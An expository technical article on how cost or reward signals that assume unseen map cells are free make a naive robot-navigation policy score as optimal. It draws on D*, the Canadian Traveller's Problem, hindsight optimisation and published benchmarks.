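# Learning signals that assume the best about what was not observed, and how they make a naive policy look optimal

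## Background: policies, costs and maps with unknown parts

A learning signal is the number a training procedure uses to judge a machine's behaviour, either a cost to lower or a reward to raise. Computing it often requires information that nobody has. A robot that has crossed half a building has no measurements of the other half, so a program that scores its route has to make a default assumption about the unseen rooms. If this assumption is favourable, so that every unseen room counts as empty and every unseen door as open, behaviour that ignores uncertainty can earn the best available score, and training will keep it. The same thing can happen wherever a score depends on partial observation, but it is easiest to see in robot navigation, where the unobserved part is a patch of grey cells on a map.

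### Policies, costs and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations the machine might have. A route is a fixed list of moves, so it doesn't help if a door turns out to be locked, whereas a policy also gives an action for that case. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) make the same distinction in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*. With a complete map, a planner only needs to find a good trajectory, but in an unknown environment it gets information along the way, so it needs to find a policy.

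A cost is whatever the designer wants less of, such as metres driven or seconds spent. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. The choice between them makes no substantive difference, but it often causes confusion. For example, *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction* (Paudel and Stein, 2023) uses distance as the cost, so it includes a footnote explaining why its "upper confidence bound" rule uses a lower bound.

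One run of a policy gives one cost, and that cost depends on the building as much as on the policy. A fair comparison has to average over the buildings the robot may meet. Fried, Shimony and colleagues (2012), in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants*, write down such an average for a traveller on a road network where some roads may be blocked. They call each possible pattern of open and blocked roads a weather $w$, with probability $p_w$, and define the cost of a policy $\pi$ as

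$$C(\pi)=\sum_{w} p_w\,C(\pi,w),$$

where $C(\pi,w)$ is the cost of following $\pi$ in weather $w$. With the real probabilities in the formula, this is the policy's true cost: what it costs on average in the real environment, including the parts it has not yet seen. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same yardstick with the sign reversed, the expected cumulative reward.

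A designer can get low-cost behaviour by planning or by training. A planner computes the lowest-cost path on the current map, moves the robot a little and repeats. Training runs a policy with adjustable parameters through many episodes, computes the learning signal for each, and shifts the parameters towards whatever scored better. *CORE Planner* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Its formula for classical planning picks the next waypoint with the lowest cost on the robot's current map. The paper's own system trains a neural network on a reward with five weighted terms, including terms for closeness to the goal and for newly seen edges of the explored area, and a bonus of 20 for arriving.

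The difference matters when the calculation includes a wrong guess. On a planner's map, a wrong guess causes a detour and is then corrected by a sensor reading, whereas an error learned from a training signal remains in the policy in every later building.

### A robot in an unfamiliar building

A robot with a laser scanner starts at the entrance of an office building. It has the coordinates of a room on the far side but no floor plan. Its software keeps an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small square cells and labels each one. ROS Wiki's *costmap 2d*, the documentation of a common open-source mapping package, lists three labels: free, occupied and unknown. A grid with unknown cells is a partial map. As the robot drives, the scanner changes unknown cells to free or occupied, but cells behind walls and closed doors stay unknown.

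The robot's belief is what its observations so far imply about where it is and what surrounds it. With an accurate scanner, the belief is essentially the partial map plus the robot's position and heading, which is roughly how Paudel and Stein define it. In general, it is a probability distribution $b_t = p(w_t \mid h_t)$ over states of the world $w_t$, given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions. The robot updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation. The belief contains everything an optimal policy needs from the past, as the technical overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

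The robot's problem is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but never the full state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that if the agent could see the full state, some policy that depends only on the current state would be optimal. With a partial view, the best move can also depend on earlier observations. For example, two robots at the same doorway may need different moves if one has already found the corridor behind it blocked.

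In principle, solving the POMDP gives the optimal policy, including when to stop and look before committing to a route, but nobody can solve it exactly at realistic sizes. In *PPCP*, Likhachev and Stentz (2006) count the states as the number of robot positions times $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of unknown cells. Their introductory example, a map of 200 by 200 cells with five unknowns, has at most about 1.3 million states. With 1,000 unknown cells, the smallest number in their large trials, the factor $2^n$ alone has 302 digits.

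In their tests on small maps of 17 by 17 cells, value iteration, a standard exact method, solved 92 per cent of the maps with six unknown cells and ran out of memory on almost all maps with more. Real-time dynamic programming, which avoids much of the work by concentrating on the states it reaches, solved only 48 per cent of the maps with 18 unknown cells. Computers have improved a great deal since 2006, but each additional unknown cell doubles the number of states, so a thousandfold increase in memory makes room for about ten more cells at best.

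Better algorithms are unlikely to rescue the exact approach either. Fried and colleagues proved that the blocked-road problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, and that even finding the best first move is that hard. They also studied a traveller who can inspect a distant road, at a cost, before setting off. On networks made of separate routes that share no roads, the problem has a fast solution without inspection. Adding inspection makes it NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Deciding when an inspection is worth its cost is therefore difficult in itself, which makes inspection tempting to leave out.

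### What to assume about the unseen cells

The cost of a path on a grid is the sum of the costs of its cells. If one of those cells has no value, the sum can't be computed. Anyone who computes a cost on a partial map must therefore fill in the missing values, and how they do so considerably affects how good a policy looks.

Counting unknown cells as free gives an optimistic estimate, the lowest cost compatible with the observations. In navigation this is called the free-space assumption, and the policy that acts as if it were true is the naive policy. Counting the same cells as blocked gives a pessimistic estimate, which is infinite if the goal lies in unseen space, because no route to it exists. Janson and colleagues come close to the blocked default but avoid this problem. They allow an action only if it is safe in every environment consistent with what the robot has perceived, including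 one in which all unobserved space is obstacle. The robot can still move through observed space to see more.

A planner can also assign unknown terrain an average value, between the optimistic and pessimistic extremes. Stentz (1996), in *Map-Based Strategies for Robot Navigation in Unknown Environments*, compared all three choices on randomly generated landscapes. A finer version gives each cell its own probability of being blocked. Likhachev and Stentz do this for places that are uncertain on a rough map, such as one made from a satellite image.

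A learned guess replaces the fixed number with a prediction. The planner that Paudel and Stein use looks at each frontier, a boundary between seen and unseen space, and a neural network predicts three things from a camera image: the probability $P_S$ that the goal can be reached that way, the expected cost $R_S$ of getting there if so, and the expected cost $R_E$ of exploring a dead end if not. The expected cost of trying frontier $a$ from belief $b$ is then

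$$Q(b,a)=D(b,a)+P_S R_S+(1-P_S)\Big[R_E+\min_{a'\neq a}Q(b,a')\Big],$$

where $D(b,a)$ is the known cost of driving to the frontier and the minimum runs over the frontiers that remain. The bracket is the price of being wrong: the wasted exploration, plus the best of the other options afterwards. Set $P_S=1$ and the bracket vanishes. Paudel and Stein's non-learned baseline does set it to 1 for every frontier, so the optimistic default amounts here to deleting one term from a formula. *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) guesses whole floor plans instead. Its diffusion model, a type of generative network best known for producing images, samples several plausible layouts of the unseen area that agree with the cells the robot has already tried, and a planner finds a route on each.

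The remaining option is to leave the unseen part out of the total cost. Many planners do this by setting a temporary goal at the edge of the observed area and computing a path only that far. Leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero, so these planners implicitly assume that the unseen part has zero cost, which is a very favourable assumption.

### Where the free-space assumption comes from

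Robotics engineers adopted the free-space assumption for planning well before anyone considered using it in a training signal. *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* (Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey, 2003) calls the general approach assumption-based planning. There are too many contingencies to plan for, so the planner makes assumptions that eliminate them, solves the remaining ordinary shortest-path problem, and alternates planning with driving.

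The standard method is D\*, short for Dynamic A\*, after the search algorithm A\*. Stentz (1993) introduced it in *Optimal and Efficient Path Planning for Unknown and Dynamic Environments* to avoid the drawbacks of two alternatives. A robot that patches its route locally around each new obstacle can take a grossly suboptimal path in cluttered spaces, or fail to reach the goal. A robot that replans from scratch at each obstacle gets good paths but needs a fast computer. D\* repairs the previous search, recomputing only what the new obstacle affects. Koenig and Likhachev, in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, give an example in which discovering one obstacle changes the distance to the goal for only about 15 per cent of the cells, and most of those changes do not affect the new path.

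Besides being fast, planning with the free-space assumption comes with a guarantee. If the robot can retrace its steps and its sensors are reliable, it will either reach the goal or learn that no route exists. Koenig and Likhachev argue that each time the robot plans, it either follows the path all the way to the goal or learns that some connection on the map is blocked, and it can learn that only once per connection. The guarantee depends on optimism. A planner that rules out only the cells it has seen to be blocked can never rule out a route that exists, while one that assumes unseen cells are blocked may give up when an open door is just out of view.

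Koenig and Smirnov called the approach "a popular technique" in *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (1997). Mugdal, Tovey and Koenig, in *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, describe D\* as "pretending that unknown terrain is unblocked", and report that it guided an autonomous vehicle 1,410 metres to its goal through unknown ground with slag heaps, trees and debris. Vehicles in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA then used D\* widely, and engineers began building it into Mars rover prototypes. Nav2, a current open-source navigation system, still treats unknown space as free unless the user turns on the option to track it, according to its *Costmap 2D* documentation.

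Both reasons for the choice apply to a robot that drives, looks and replans, and neither justifies using the length of the optimistic path as a grade.

### Three ways to score a policy

The estimated cost is the cost computed before the robot acts. In Koenig and Likhachev's smallest example, a robot in cell B1 has to reach cell E3, each move costs one, and diagonal moves are allowed. If unknown cells are counted as free, the shortest path runs through C1 and D2, for an estimated cost of 3. On reaching C1, the robot senses that D2 is blocked, so it goes through D1 and E2 instead and arrives after 4 moves in total. The realised cost, which is the cost of the moves the robot actually makes, is therefore 4. It is 1 higher than the estimate because the robot wrongly assumed that D2 was free.

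The replayed cost is calculated after the trip, on the map the robot ended with, to estimate how another policy would have done. Suppose a robot has driven 40 metres along a winding corridor to its goal. At the start it saw a door 5 metres away in the opposite direction but never tried it. A second policy would have gone to the door first. If the space behind the door counts as free and the goal is 12 metres from the door in a straight line, the replayed cost of the second policy is 17 metres. If the door counts as blocked, the robot drives 5 metres to the door, 5 back to the start and 40 along the corridor, so the replayed cost is 50 metres. The final map is more complete than the first one, but it still has unknown parts exactly where the second policy would have gone.

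Paudel and Stein compute both versions. Their robot has several policies to choose from, and after each trip it replays the ones it did not use. With the free default, the replay gives a lower bound on what a policy could have cost. They use this bound to rule out policies that could not have done better even with luck, which is a sound use of an optimistic number. The blocked default is right when the building has no loops, because then no unseen exit can be a shortcut to the goal. For buildings in between, they average the two numbers, weighted by the probability that an undiscovered shortcut exists, and acknowledge that the result may no longer be a true lower bound. The choice of default makes no difference for the policy that actually drove, since a replay on its own record reproduces its behaviour exactly.

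Only the realised cost needs no default assumption, but each value requires a real or simulated trip. A single trip may be lucky or unlucky, so approaching the true cost requires averaging many. The estimated and replayed costs are easier to obtain, which makes them attractive as learning signals, but they make the naive policy look optimal when they use the free default.

Learning signals can act as proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the true cost. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward a designer wrote and the outcome they wanted. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose.

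## Why the naive policy is optimal under an optimistic estimate

Suppose a designer trains a robot on its estimated cost and counts every unknown cell as free. Write $w^+$ for the world that this default describes: the cells the robot has seen are as it saw them, and everything else is open floor. The learning signal for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$S(\pi)=C(\pi,w^+),$$

the cost of following $\pi$ in $w^+$. The signal replaces the average over worlds in the true cost with the cost in a single world, the most convenient one.

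### The derivation

Let $d(w^+)$ be the length of the shortest path to the goal in $w^+$. Any policy that reaches the goal in $w^+$ drives some path there, and no path is shorter than the shortest, so $S(\pi)\ge d(w^+)$. The naive policy plans exactly this shortest path. Nothing in $w^+$ blocks it, so the robot never has to replan and pays $d(w^+)$. Therefore

$$S(\pi_{\text{naive}})=d(w^+)\le S(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

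Stopping to look lowers a policy's score in $w^+$ as it would anywhere else, but the policy can find nothing in $w^+$ that would shorten its path. It therefore scores worse than the naive policy by at least the penalty for looking.

Training averages the signal over many partial maps. Because the inequality holds on each map, it also holds for the average, so collecting more maps doesn't help. A larger network doesn't help either, because the inequality holds for every policy, including those no network could represent. If anything, a more capable learner gets closer to the naive policy. A weak learner may miss this optimum and end up with a lower true cost by accident.

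The signal also leaves part of the behaviour undetermined. A robot in $w^+$ never meets a blocked door, so a policy that turns round at a blocked door and one that stands in front of it forever get the same score. If the trained robot does turn round, something other than this signal causes it to, such as a planner that the designer built in.

### The estimate has to be the signal

The argument applies only if training minimises the optimistic estimate. A robot can use the free-space assumption in other ways without this problem. For example, it may plan with D\* while its designer tunes the planner's settings to reduce the distance it actually drives, or a neural network trained to reduce that distance may take the optimistic path length as an input. In both cases, a wrong guess adds to the measured distance. Over enough trips, the policy with the lowest average distance is the one with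 the lowest expected distance, and that policy is naive only if ignoring the uncertainty really is best. Training may still stop short of it, depending on what experience the robot collects.

The same derivation applies to simulated trips if a designer builds the training environments from partial maps and leaves the unknown cells empty. The robot then drives in $w^+$, so its realised cost in the simulator equals $S(\pi)$, even though nobody deliberately put an estimate into the signal.

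### The fork example

A robot has to reach a room. It can take a known route of 20 metres or try a passage it has never entered, which is open with probability $q$. If the passage is open, the trip is 10 metres. If it is blocked, the robot finds out after 8 metres, walks back to the start and takes the known route, for a total of 36 metres. Before setting off, the robot can also check whether the passage is open, which counts as 1 extra metre.

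| Behaviour | Cost if open | Cost if blocked | True cost at $q=0.5$ | Optimistic signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the passage (naive) | 10 | 36 | 23 | 10 |
| Take the known route | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Look first, then choose | 11 | 21 | 16 | 11 |

The last column is a copy of the "open" column, so it doesn't depend on $q$. Even if the passage were open only one time in a thousand, entering it would still get the best score.

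Suppose the robot starts training with the policy of looking first. Training on the optimistic signal moves it to the naive policy, which improves the signal from 11 to 10 but raises the true cost from 16 to 23. A designer who watches only the training curve sees a 9 per cent improvement, although the true cost has risen by 44 per cent. The robot now does worse than one that ignores the passage altogether.

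The signal is too low by 13 metres for the naive policy, 5 metres for looking first and 0 for the known route. An equal error on all three would leave their order unchanged, but the error is 8 metres larger for the naive policy than for looking first, which is enough to reverse a true difference of 7 metres.

For other values of $q$, the true costs are

$$\text{naive: }36-26q,\qquad \text{known route: }20,\qquad \text{look first: }21-10q.$$

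The known route is best if $q$ is below 0.1, because the passage is open too rarely to be worth checking. Looking first is best from 0.1 to $15/16$ (about 0.94), and the naive policy is best only above that. But the naive policy beats the known route once $q$ is above about 0.62, so a designer who compared only these two could easily conclude that the naive policy was fine.

The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but experiments show the same pattern. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (Lee and Ornik, 2026) compared an optimistic planner, which assumes all unseen edges are open, with a viewpoint planner, which gets a bonus for passing good viewpoints. On a terrain map of Charleston, West Virginia, with no obstacles added, the optimistic planner had the lower average cost, 147.62 against 150.49. When each of three obstacles was present with probability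 0.2, the viewpoint planner had the lower cost, 151.31 against 153.37. At probability 0.8, its advantage grew to more than 5 units.

The layout also matters. On a grid with raised plateaus and narrow corridors, where half of the critical edges were blocked on average, the optimistic planner's average cost was 43.75 and the viewpoint planner's was 36.00. An older and much slower method, which explicitly compares going straight to the goal with going to look first, averaged 34.00. On a large set of randomly generated maps of the same kind, the gap was smaller, with averages of 43.39 for the optimistic planner and 42.61 for the viewpoint planner. The optimistic planner did better on a third of these maps, and did better on average on those with six plateaus. Lee and Ornik suspect that the six-plateau maps offer more alternative routes, which makes backtracking shorter. In the fork, this would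 correspond to reducing the 36 metres.

Sometimes a learner trained on the right quantity does no better than the optimistic policy because little improvement is possible. In *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (2015), learned policies for a road network with randomly missing roads converged to the same average distance as the optimistic policy, which was close to optimal on those networks. Naive behavior in a trained robot therefore does not prove that the learning signal was bad, unless we also know how much looking would have helped.

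### The value of a look

The value of information is how much the agent's expected true travel distance falls when it looks before committing to a route. In the fork at $q=0.5$, the robot's best expected distance without looking is 20 metres. With a free look, it would travel 10 or 20 metres with equal probability, or 15 on average. The look is therefore worth 5 metres, but it adds 1 metre, so the robot gains 4. More generally, a look is worth $10q$ metres for $q$ up to about 0.62 and $16(1-q)$ metres above that. Its value peaks at about 6.2 metres, where the naive policy and the known route are equally good.

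The concept of the value of information goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on information value theory, as Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) note in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*. They measure it as the difference between the value of acting on every observation and the value of ignoring all of them, and show that this difference is never negative. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) prove the same for a single observation in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*. An agent can always ignore what it has seen and do what it would have done anyway, so an observation can't make its best option worse unless observing itself lowers its reward.

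Under the optimistic signal, looking always has a value of exactly zero. The signal contains only one world, so an observation has only one possible result and can't change the decision. The same would be true if that one world were unfavourable. With the passage assumed blocked, the three scores in the fork are 36, 20 and 21, so the robot takes the known route and still never looks.

Filling in averages doesn't solve this either. Nikolova and Karger (2008), in *Route Planning under Uncertainty*, give an example with two ways to a destination. One is a single road that costs slightly less than $p$. The other leads at no cost to a junction with $n$ parallel roads, each of which independently costs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A planner that replaces each unknown cost with its average calculates a cost of $p$ beyond the junction, so it takes the single road. But a driver at the junction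 can see the cost of every road and choose one that costs 0, unless all of them cost 1, which has probability $p^n$. With $p=0.5$ and ten roads, the planner's route costs about 0.5, while the other has an expected cost of about 0.001. Each average is correct, but the planner doesn't account for the driver choosing a road after seeing the costs.

The published example closest to the fork opens *Canadian Traveler Problem with Remote Sensing* (Bnaya, Felner and Shimony, 2009). A route costs 8 if a doubtful road is open and 16 if the traveller finds it blocked on arrival, while a safe route costs 12. If the road is equally likely to be open or blocked, trying it costs 12 on average. Knowing its state in advance would reduce the average to 10, so a look that costs 1 is worthwhile. The paper's general rule is to look whenever the value of the information exceeds the cost of looking.

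They tested this rule on 50 simulated cases per setting, on a network of 50 junctions where each look cost 5. With 60 per cent of roads blocked, the total cost was 313 for a traveller who never looked, 407 for one who always checked the whole planned path, and 294 for one who followed the rule. With 10 per cent blocked, never looking was best by about 1, much as in the fork at high $q$.

Their simplified version of the rule assumes that every road except the one in question is open. At 60 per cent blocked, its cost was 333, more than never looking, although at 50 per cent it was the best of the four. These differences are rough because there were so few cases. Still, the poor result has a plausible cause. By assuming the other roads are open, the rule underestimates how bad the alternatives are, which can lead to looking at the wrong roads.

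### The Canadian Traveller's Problem

The formal version of the fork is the Canadian Traveller's Problem, which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1991. The earlier definition of a policy's true cost as a sum over weathers was based on this problem. The driver must reach one end of a road to see whether snow has blocked it, and the weather doesn't change during the trip. In the most common version, each road has a known cost and a known probability of being blocked, independent of the others, and the aim is to minimise the expected cost of the trip.

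In *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem*, Eyerich, Keller and Helmert (2010) asked how much the optimistic policy loses on this problem. They noted that although many papers discussed the problem, the usual approach was still to follow the shortest path that might be open, however unlikely it was to be open all the way.

They average only over weathers in which the goal is reachable, because when no route exists every policy has an infinite cost, and so does any average that includes such a weather. This is itself a favourable assumption about something unobserved, but it can't change which policy is best, since all policies fail equally when there is no route.

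All the policies they compare choose the next move in the same way. For each place where the driver could learn something new, they add the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost, and pick the lowest total. They differ only in the estimate. With $\mathbb{E}_w$ for the average over weathers, the four estimates from the starting point are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{optimistic}} &= \min_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,C(\pi,w)\\
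C_{\text{hindsight}} &= \mathbb{E}_w\big[\min_{\pi} C(\pi,w)\big]\\
C^{*} &= \min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[C(\pi,w)\big]\\
C_{\text{rollout}} &= \mathbb{E}_w\big[C(\pi_{\text{naive}},w)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The optimistic estimate is the length of the shortest path if all unknown roads are open. The hindsight estimate is the average length of the shortest open path over many random weathers, with each path chosen as if the driver knew the weather. $C^*$ is the true optimum, the expected distance under the best policy that a driver who doesn't know the weather can follow. The last estimate, which the paper calls optimistic rollout, is the average distance travelled, including wrong turns, when the naive policy is simulated in many random weathers.

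Since exact methods can't compute $C^*$ on realistic networks, Eyerich and colleagues approximate it with UCT, a search method that simulates many trips and increasingly chooses the moves that have led to shorter trips, while still occasionally trying the others. They prove that the UCT estimate converges to $C^*$ as the number of simulated trips grows.

In the fork at $q=0.5$, the optimistic estimate is 10. The hindsight estimate is 15, because a driver who knew the weather would have a cost of 10 half the time and 20 the other half. The true optimum is 16, achieved by looking first. Optimistic rollout gives 23, the true cost of the naive policy.

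These values are in the order that Eyerich and colleagues prove for every instance of the problem:

$$C_{\text{optimistic}}\;\le\;C_{\text{hindsight}}\;\le\;C^{*}\;\le\;C_{\text{rollout}}.$$

The first inequality holds because the cost in the best weather can't exceed the average over weathers. The second holds because, in each weather, the best path for that weather costs no more than any fixed policy does, so the average cost of the best paths is no more than the average cost of any policy, including the optimal one. The third holds because the naive policy is a real policy, so its expected cost can't be lower than the optimal policy's.

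They also prove that the ratio between any two of these values can be arbitrarily large. In the fork, if the known route is 2,000 metres long instead of 20, the first value, the optimistic estimate, is still 10, but the second, the hindsight estimate, rises to 1,005. The last two values move apart if the fork has $k$ separate passages instead of one, each slightly shorter than the known route and almost certainly blocked just before the goal. The naive policy tries each passage in turn before taking the known route, so it travels about $2k+1$ times as far as a robot that takes the known route at once. According to the summary in *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026), $2k+1$ is also the smallest worst-case factor that any deterministic strategy can guarantee when up to $k$ roads may be blocked.

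#### One map, four different mistakes and one good route

Eyerich and colleagues drew a small road map on which three of the four estimates each lead to a different bad trip. The best plan is to drive 20 units to a junction and another 70 to the goal, a total of 90. A direct road from the start to the goal is 100 units long.

From the junction, a side road of cost 40 leads to a final stretch of cost 0 that is almost certainly blocked. If that stretch were open, the whole trip would cost 60, so the optimistic policy drives there. It finds the stretch blocked, returns to the junction and continues to the goal, for a total cost of 170.

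The hindsight estimate is too low in another part of the map. A road of cost 10 leads to a place with three onward roads, each of which costs 60 and ends at a stretch that is open half the time. With probability 7/8 at least one of the three is open, and a driver who knew which one would reach the goal at a total cost of 70. The hindsight estimate for this direction is therefore only 75. But a driver who gets there cannot tell which of the three to take, so the policy turns back and reaches the goal at a total cost of 110.

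Optimistic rollout avoids both traps but takes the direct road, which costs 100. Only UCT finds the trip that costs 90. In optimistic rollout's simulations, the naive policy always wastes 80 on the side road after reaching the junction, so the junction looks much worse than it is.

#### The benchmarks

The map was designed to make the policies fail, so the benchmarks are better evidence of how much the choice matters. Eyerich and colleagues generated ten random road networks with 20 locations and about 50 roads, and ten with 50 locations and about 135 roads. They gave each road a random whole-number cost from 1 to 50 and a random probability of being blocked between 0 and 1. They ran every policy 1,000 times on each network, using 10,000 simulated trips for each estimate that required simulation.

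| Estimate behind the policy | Average cost, 20 locations | Average cost, 50 locations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 186.5 | 303.7 |
| Hindsight | 165.7 | 275.4 |
| Optimistic rollout | 162.2 | 259.5 |
| UCT without guidance | 185.9 | 392.1 |
| UCT guided by the optimistic estimate | 155.4 | 244.7 |

Guided UCT reduced the average cost by 16.7 per cent on the small networks and 19.4 per cent on the large ones compared with the optimistic policy. The true optimum on these networks is unknown and may be lower still, so the optimistic policy wastes at least this much there. However, about half of all roads were blocked on average, and a robot in an ordinary office building would find fewer of its routes blocked.

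Optimistic rollout had a lower average cost than the naive, optimistic policy on all twenty networks. For each possible first move, it simulates the naive policy from there, including any wrong turns, and chooses the move with the lowest simulated cost. Counting the wrong turns was enough for an improvement of 13 to 15 per cent, even though the simulated policy was still the naive one. Hindsight had a higher average cost than the naive policy on four of the twenty networks.

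The two UCT rows show that an optimistic estimate can be very useful if it isn't the final measure. Unguided UCT converges to the right answer eventually, but its first simulated trips move at random, and on the large networks 10,000 trips were far too few. The guided version starts as if each move had already been tried 20 times at its optimistic cost. This steers the early trips towards the goal, and as more trips are simulated, their costs outweigh the initial guess. The results were about the same for any number of assumed tries between 5 and 80, but significantly worse with 0 or 1.

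Eyerich and colleagues also ran their policies on the networks that Bnaya and colleagues used, but without letting them buy looks at roads elsewhere. With 60 per cent of roads blocked, guided UCT cost 7.1 per cent less than the optimistic policy, while the rule that buys a look when its estimated value exceeds its price cost 6.1 per cent less. With 30 per cent blocked, the rule did better, saving 4.7 per cent compared with 2.6 per cent for guided UCT. Drivers see the roads at each junction for free, so they can apparently get much of the value of information by choosing which junctions to pass through.

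All of this concerns planners, but the benchmarks suggest roughly how well a policy trained on the optimistic estimate would perform on such networks.

### Why averaging over known worlds is still too optimistic

Planning with the second of the four estimates is usually called hindsight optimisation. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, used it to outperform several other planners on many problems, and also gave examples where it goes wrong. Hindsight optimisation looks like a proper treatment of uncertainty because it includes the bad worlds with their correct probabilities. In the fork, its estimate changes with $q$, unlike the optimistic one.

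The remaining error comes from the order of two operations. To find the true optimum, we fix a policy and then average over worlds, so the same policy has to cope with all of them. To calculate the hindsight estimate, we pick the best path for each world and then average, which would be correct for an agent that knew which world it was in before choosing. The hindsight estimate therefore assumes that the agent will know the unseen part without having looked, whereas the optimistic estimate assumes that the unseen part is favourable. In the fork, the hindsight estimate is 1 metre too low because it leaves out the distance that looking adds.

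Whether this small error changes the robot's behaviour depends on how it uses the estimate. Suppose that $q=0.6$ and the robot considers half a metre at a time, adding the distance for the next move to the hindsight estimate from there. If it steps into the passage and the passage is open, the total is 10 metres. If the passage is blocked, the estimate assumes that the robot knows this and turns round at once, for a total of 21. The average is 14.4. Looking first adds 1 metre to an average of 14, for a total of 15, so the robot takes the step. The comparison favours another step each time, so the robot walks the full 8 metres without looking. Its true average is 20.4 metres, compared with 15 if it had looked first. If the robot instead has to treat the 8 metres as a single move, the estimate includes the walk back, and the robot looks first.

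Arora and colleagues use a well-known puzzle to make a similar point. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the other door earns a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 1. An all-knowing agent always earns 100, so this is the hindsight estimate. An agent that just opens a door earns 50 on average, and one that listens first earns 99. They conclude that hindsight planners never listen, which is true of planners that consider only the actions an all-knowing agent would take. But a planner that scores each first action separately would score opening a door at 50 and listening at 99, so it would listen. The robot in the fork example likewise looks if the 8 metres are a single move.

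Their more general result is a lower bound on the loss. If an action is useful only for what it reveals, a planner that never takes it falls short of the optimum by at least the value of the information minus what must be given up to get it. In the fork at $q=0.5$, this bound is $5-1=4$ metres. The naive policy loses 7 metres because it also makes the wrong choice between the two routes.

The conclusion of Arora and colleagues is better supported for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. Designers often use a planner that has the complete map as the expert, because it is fast and its paths are perfect. This planner never needs to look at anything, so its demonstrations contain no looks to copy, and a policy that reproduces them as well as possible won't look either.

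Training on hindsight works well for some problems. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, used hindsight values as the training signal for tasks such as assigning virtual machines to physical servers in a data centre. In that task, the uncertainty is about future requests, which arrive whatever the system does. In a simulation with real request data, their best policy kept 4.33 fewer servers active on average than a standard rule of thumb, and even a planner that knew all future requests could have kept only about 4.96 fewer active. Three ordinary reinforcement learning methods did slightly worse than the rule of thumb.

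Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight values are always too favourable. They define the hindsight bias as the over-estimate for the action that looks best in hindsight minus the over-estimate for the action that really is best. If the two over-estimates are equal, the bias is zero and the two actions keep their true order, however large the over-estimates are. They prove that the total loss can't exceed the sum of these biases over the steps of the task. The same reasoning explains the fork, where the optimistic signal favours the naive policy over looking first by 8 metres, and the loss is 7.

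A robot in an unfamiliar building is worse off than the data centre. The data centre sees new requests as they arrive, without having to act, so hindsight doesn't leave out any effort needed to observe them. The robot has to make an effort to find out whether a passage is closed, and the hindsight signal makes that effort look unnecessary. Hindsight values can fail even without this difficulty. Sinclair and colleagues prove that in some problems of the type they study, where no action can influence the uncertainty, the loss from following hindsight values grows in proportion to the length of the task.

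## What the free-space assumption costs in practice

The fork is an invented example, and about half of all roads were blocked in the Canadian Traveller benchmarks, so the free-space assumption may do less harm on ordinary terrain. Most published measurements concern robots that plan with the assumption. There is much less evidence about training on it, and the closest study, from 2026, uses a simulator made from videos of people walking.

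### The worst case for a robot that replans

Koenig and colleagues studied how badly D\* can do on the worst possible terrain. They model the terrain as a graph with $n$ vertices, where $n$ on a grid is the number of cells, including blocked ones. The total travel of a robot that explores methodically and backs out of every dead end grows in proportion to $n$, and no method can guarantee slower growth. They proved that the worst case for D\* exceeds the best possible worst case by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\log n/\log\log n$ and no faster than $\sqrt n$.

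These two limits are far apart. On a map of 200 by 200 cells, the first is about 4.5 (with natural logarithms) and the second is 200. Mudgal and colleagues later narrowed the gap by lowering the upper limit to $\log^2 n$ for graphs in general (about 112 on the same map) and $\log n$ for planar graphs (about 11), which can be drawn without lines crossing. All these figures leave out constant factors, so they can be used to compare the limits but not to predict how far a robot would drive.

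A grid with moves in four directions gets the better bound because it is planar. Mudgal and colleagues prove this by adding up detours. Each time the robot finds a blocked cell, its remaining distance grows by at most the length of a detour to the cell just beyond it, so the total distance is at most $n$ plus the sum of these detours. A long detour and the blocked cell together form a long loop in the graph, and Euler's formula for planar graphs limits the number of detours of length $w$ or more to about $2n/w$. The map with 40,000 cells can have at most about 800 detours of at least 100 moves, but only about 80 of at least 1,000. Adding up all lengths gives a total of order $n\log n$.

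In a general graph, connections can cross, which allows more long loops. Diagonal moves on a grid also cross, so the better bound doesn't directly apply to robots that make them.

Only the upper bound is lower on grids. The original lower bound used a graph with distances that could not occur on a real map, but *Improved Analysis of D\** (Tovey, Greenberg and Koenig, 2003) showed that the lower bound is just as high on grids. Koenig and Smirnov had already found that the assumption gives good guarantees on grids but is not worst-case optimal in general. For cases where its guarantee is too weak, they proposed Basic-VECA, an algorithm whose worst case stays within a user-chosen constant factor of the optimum.

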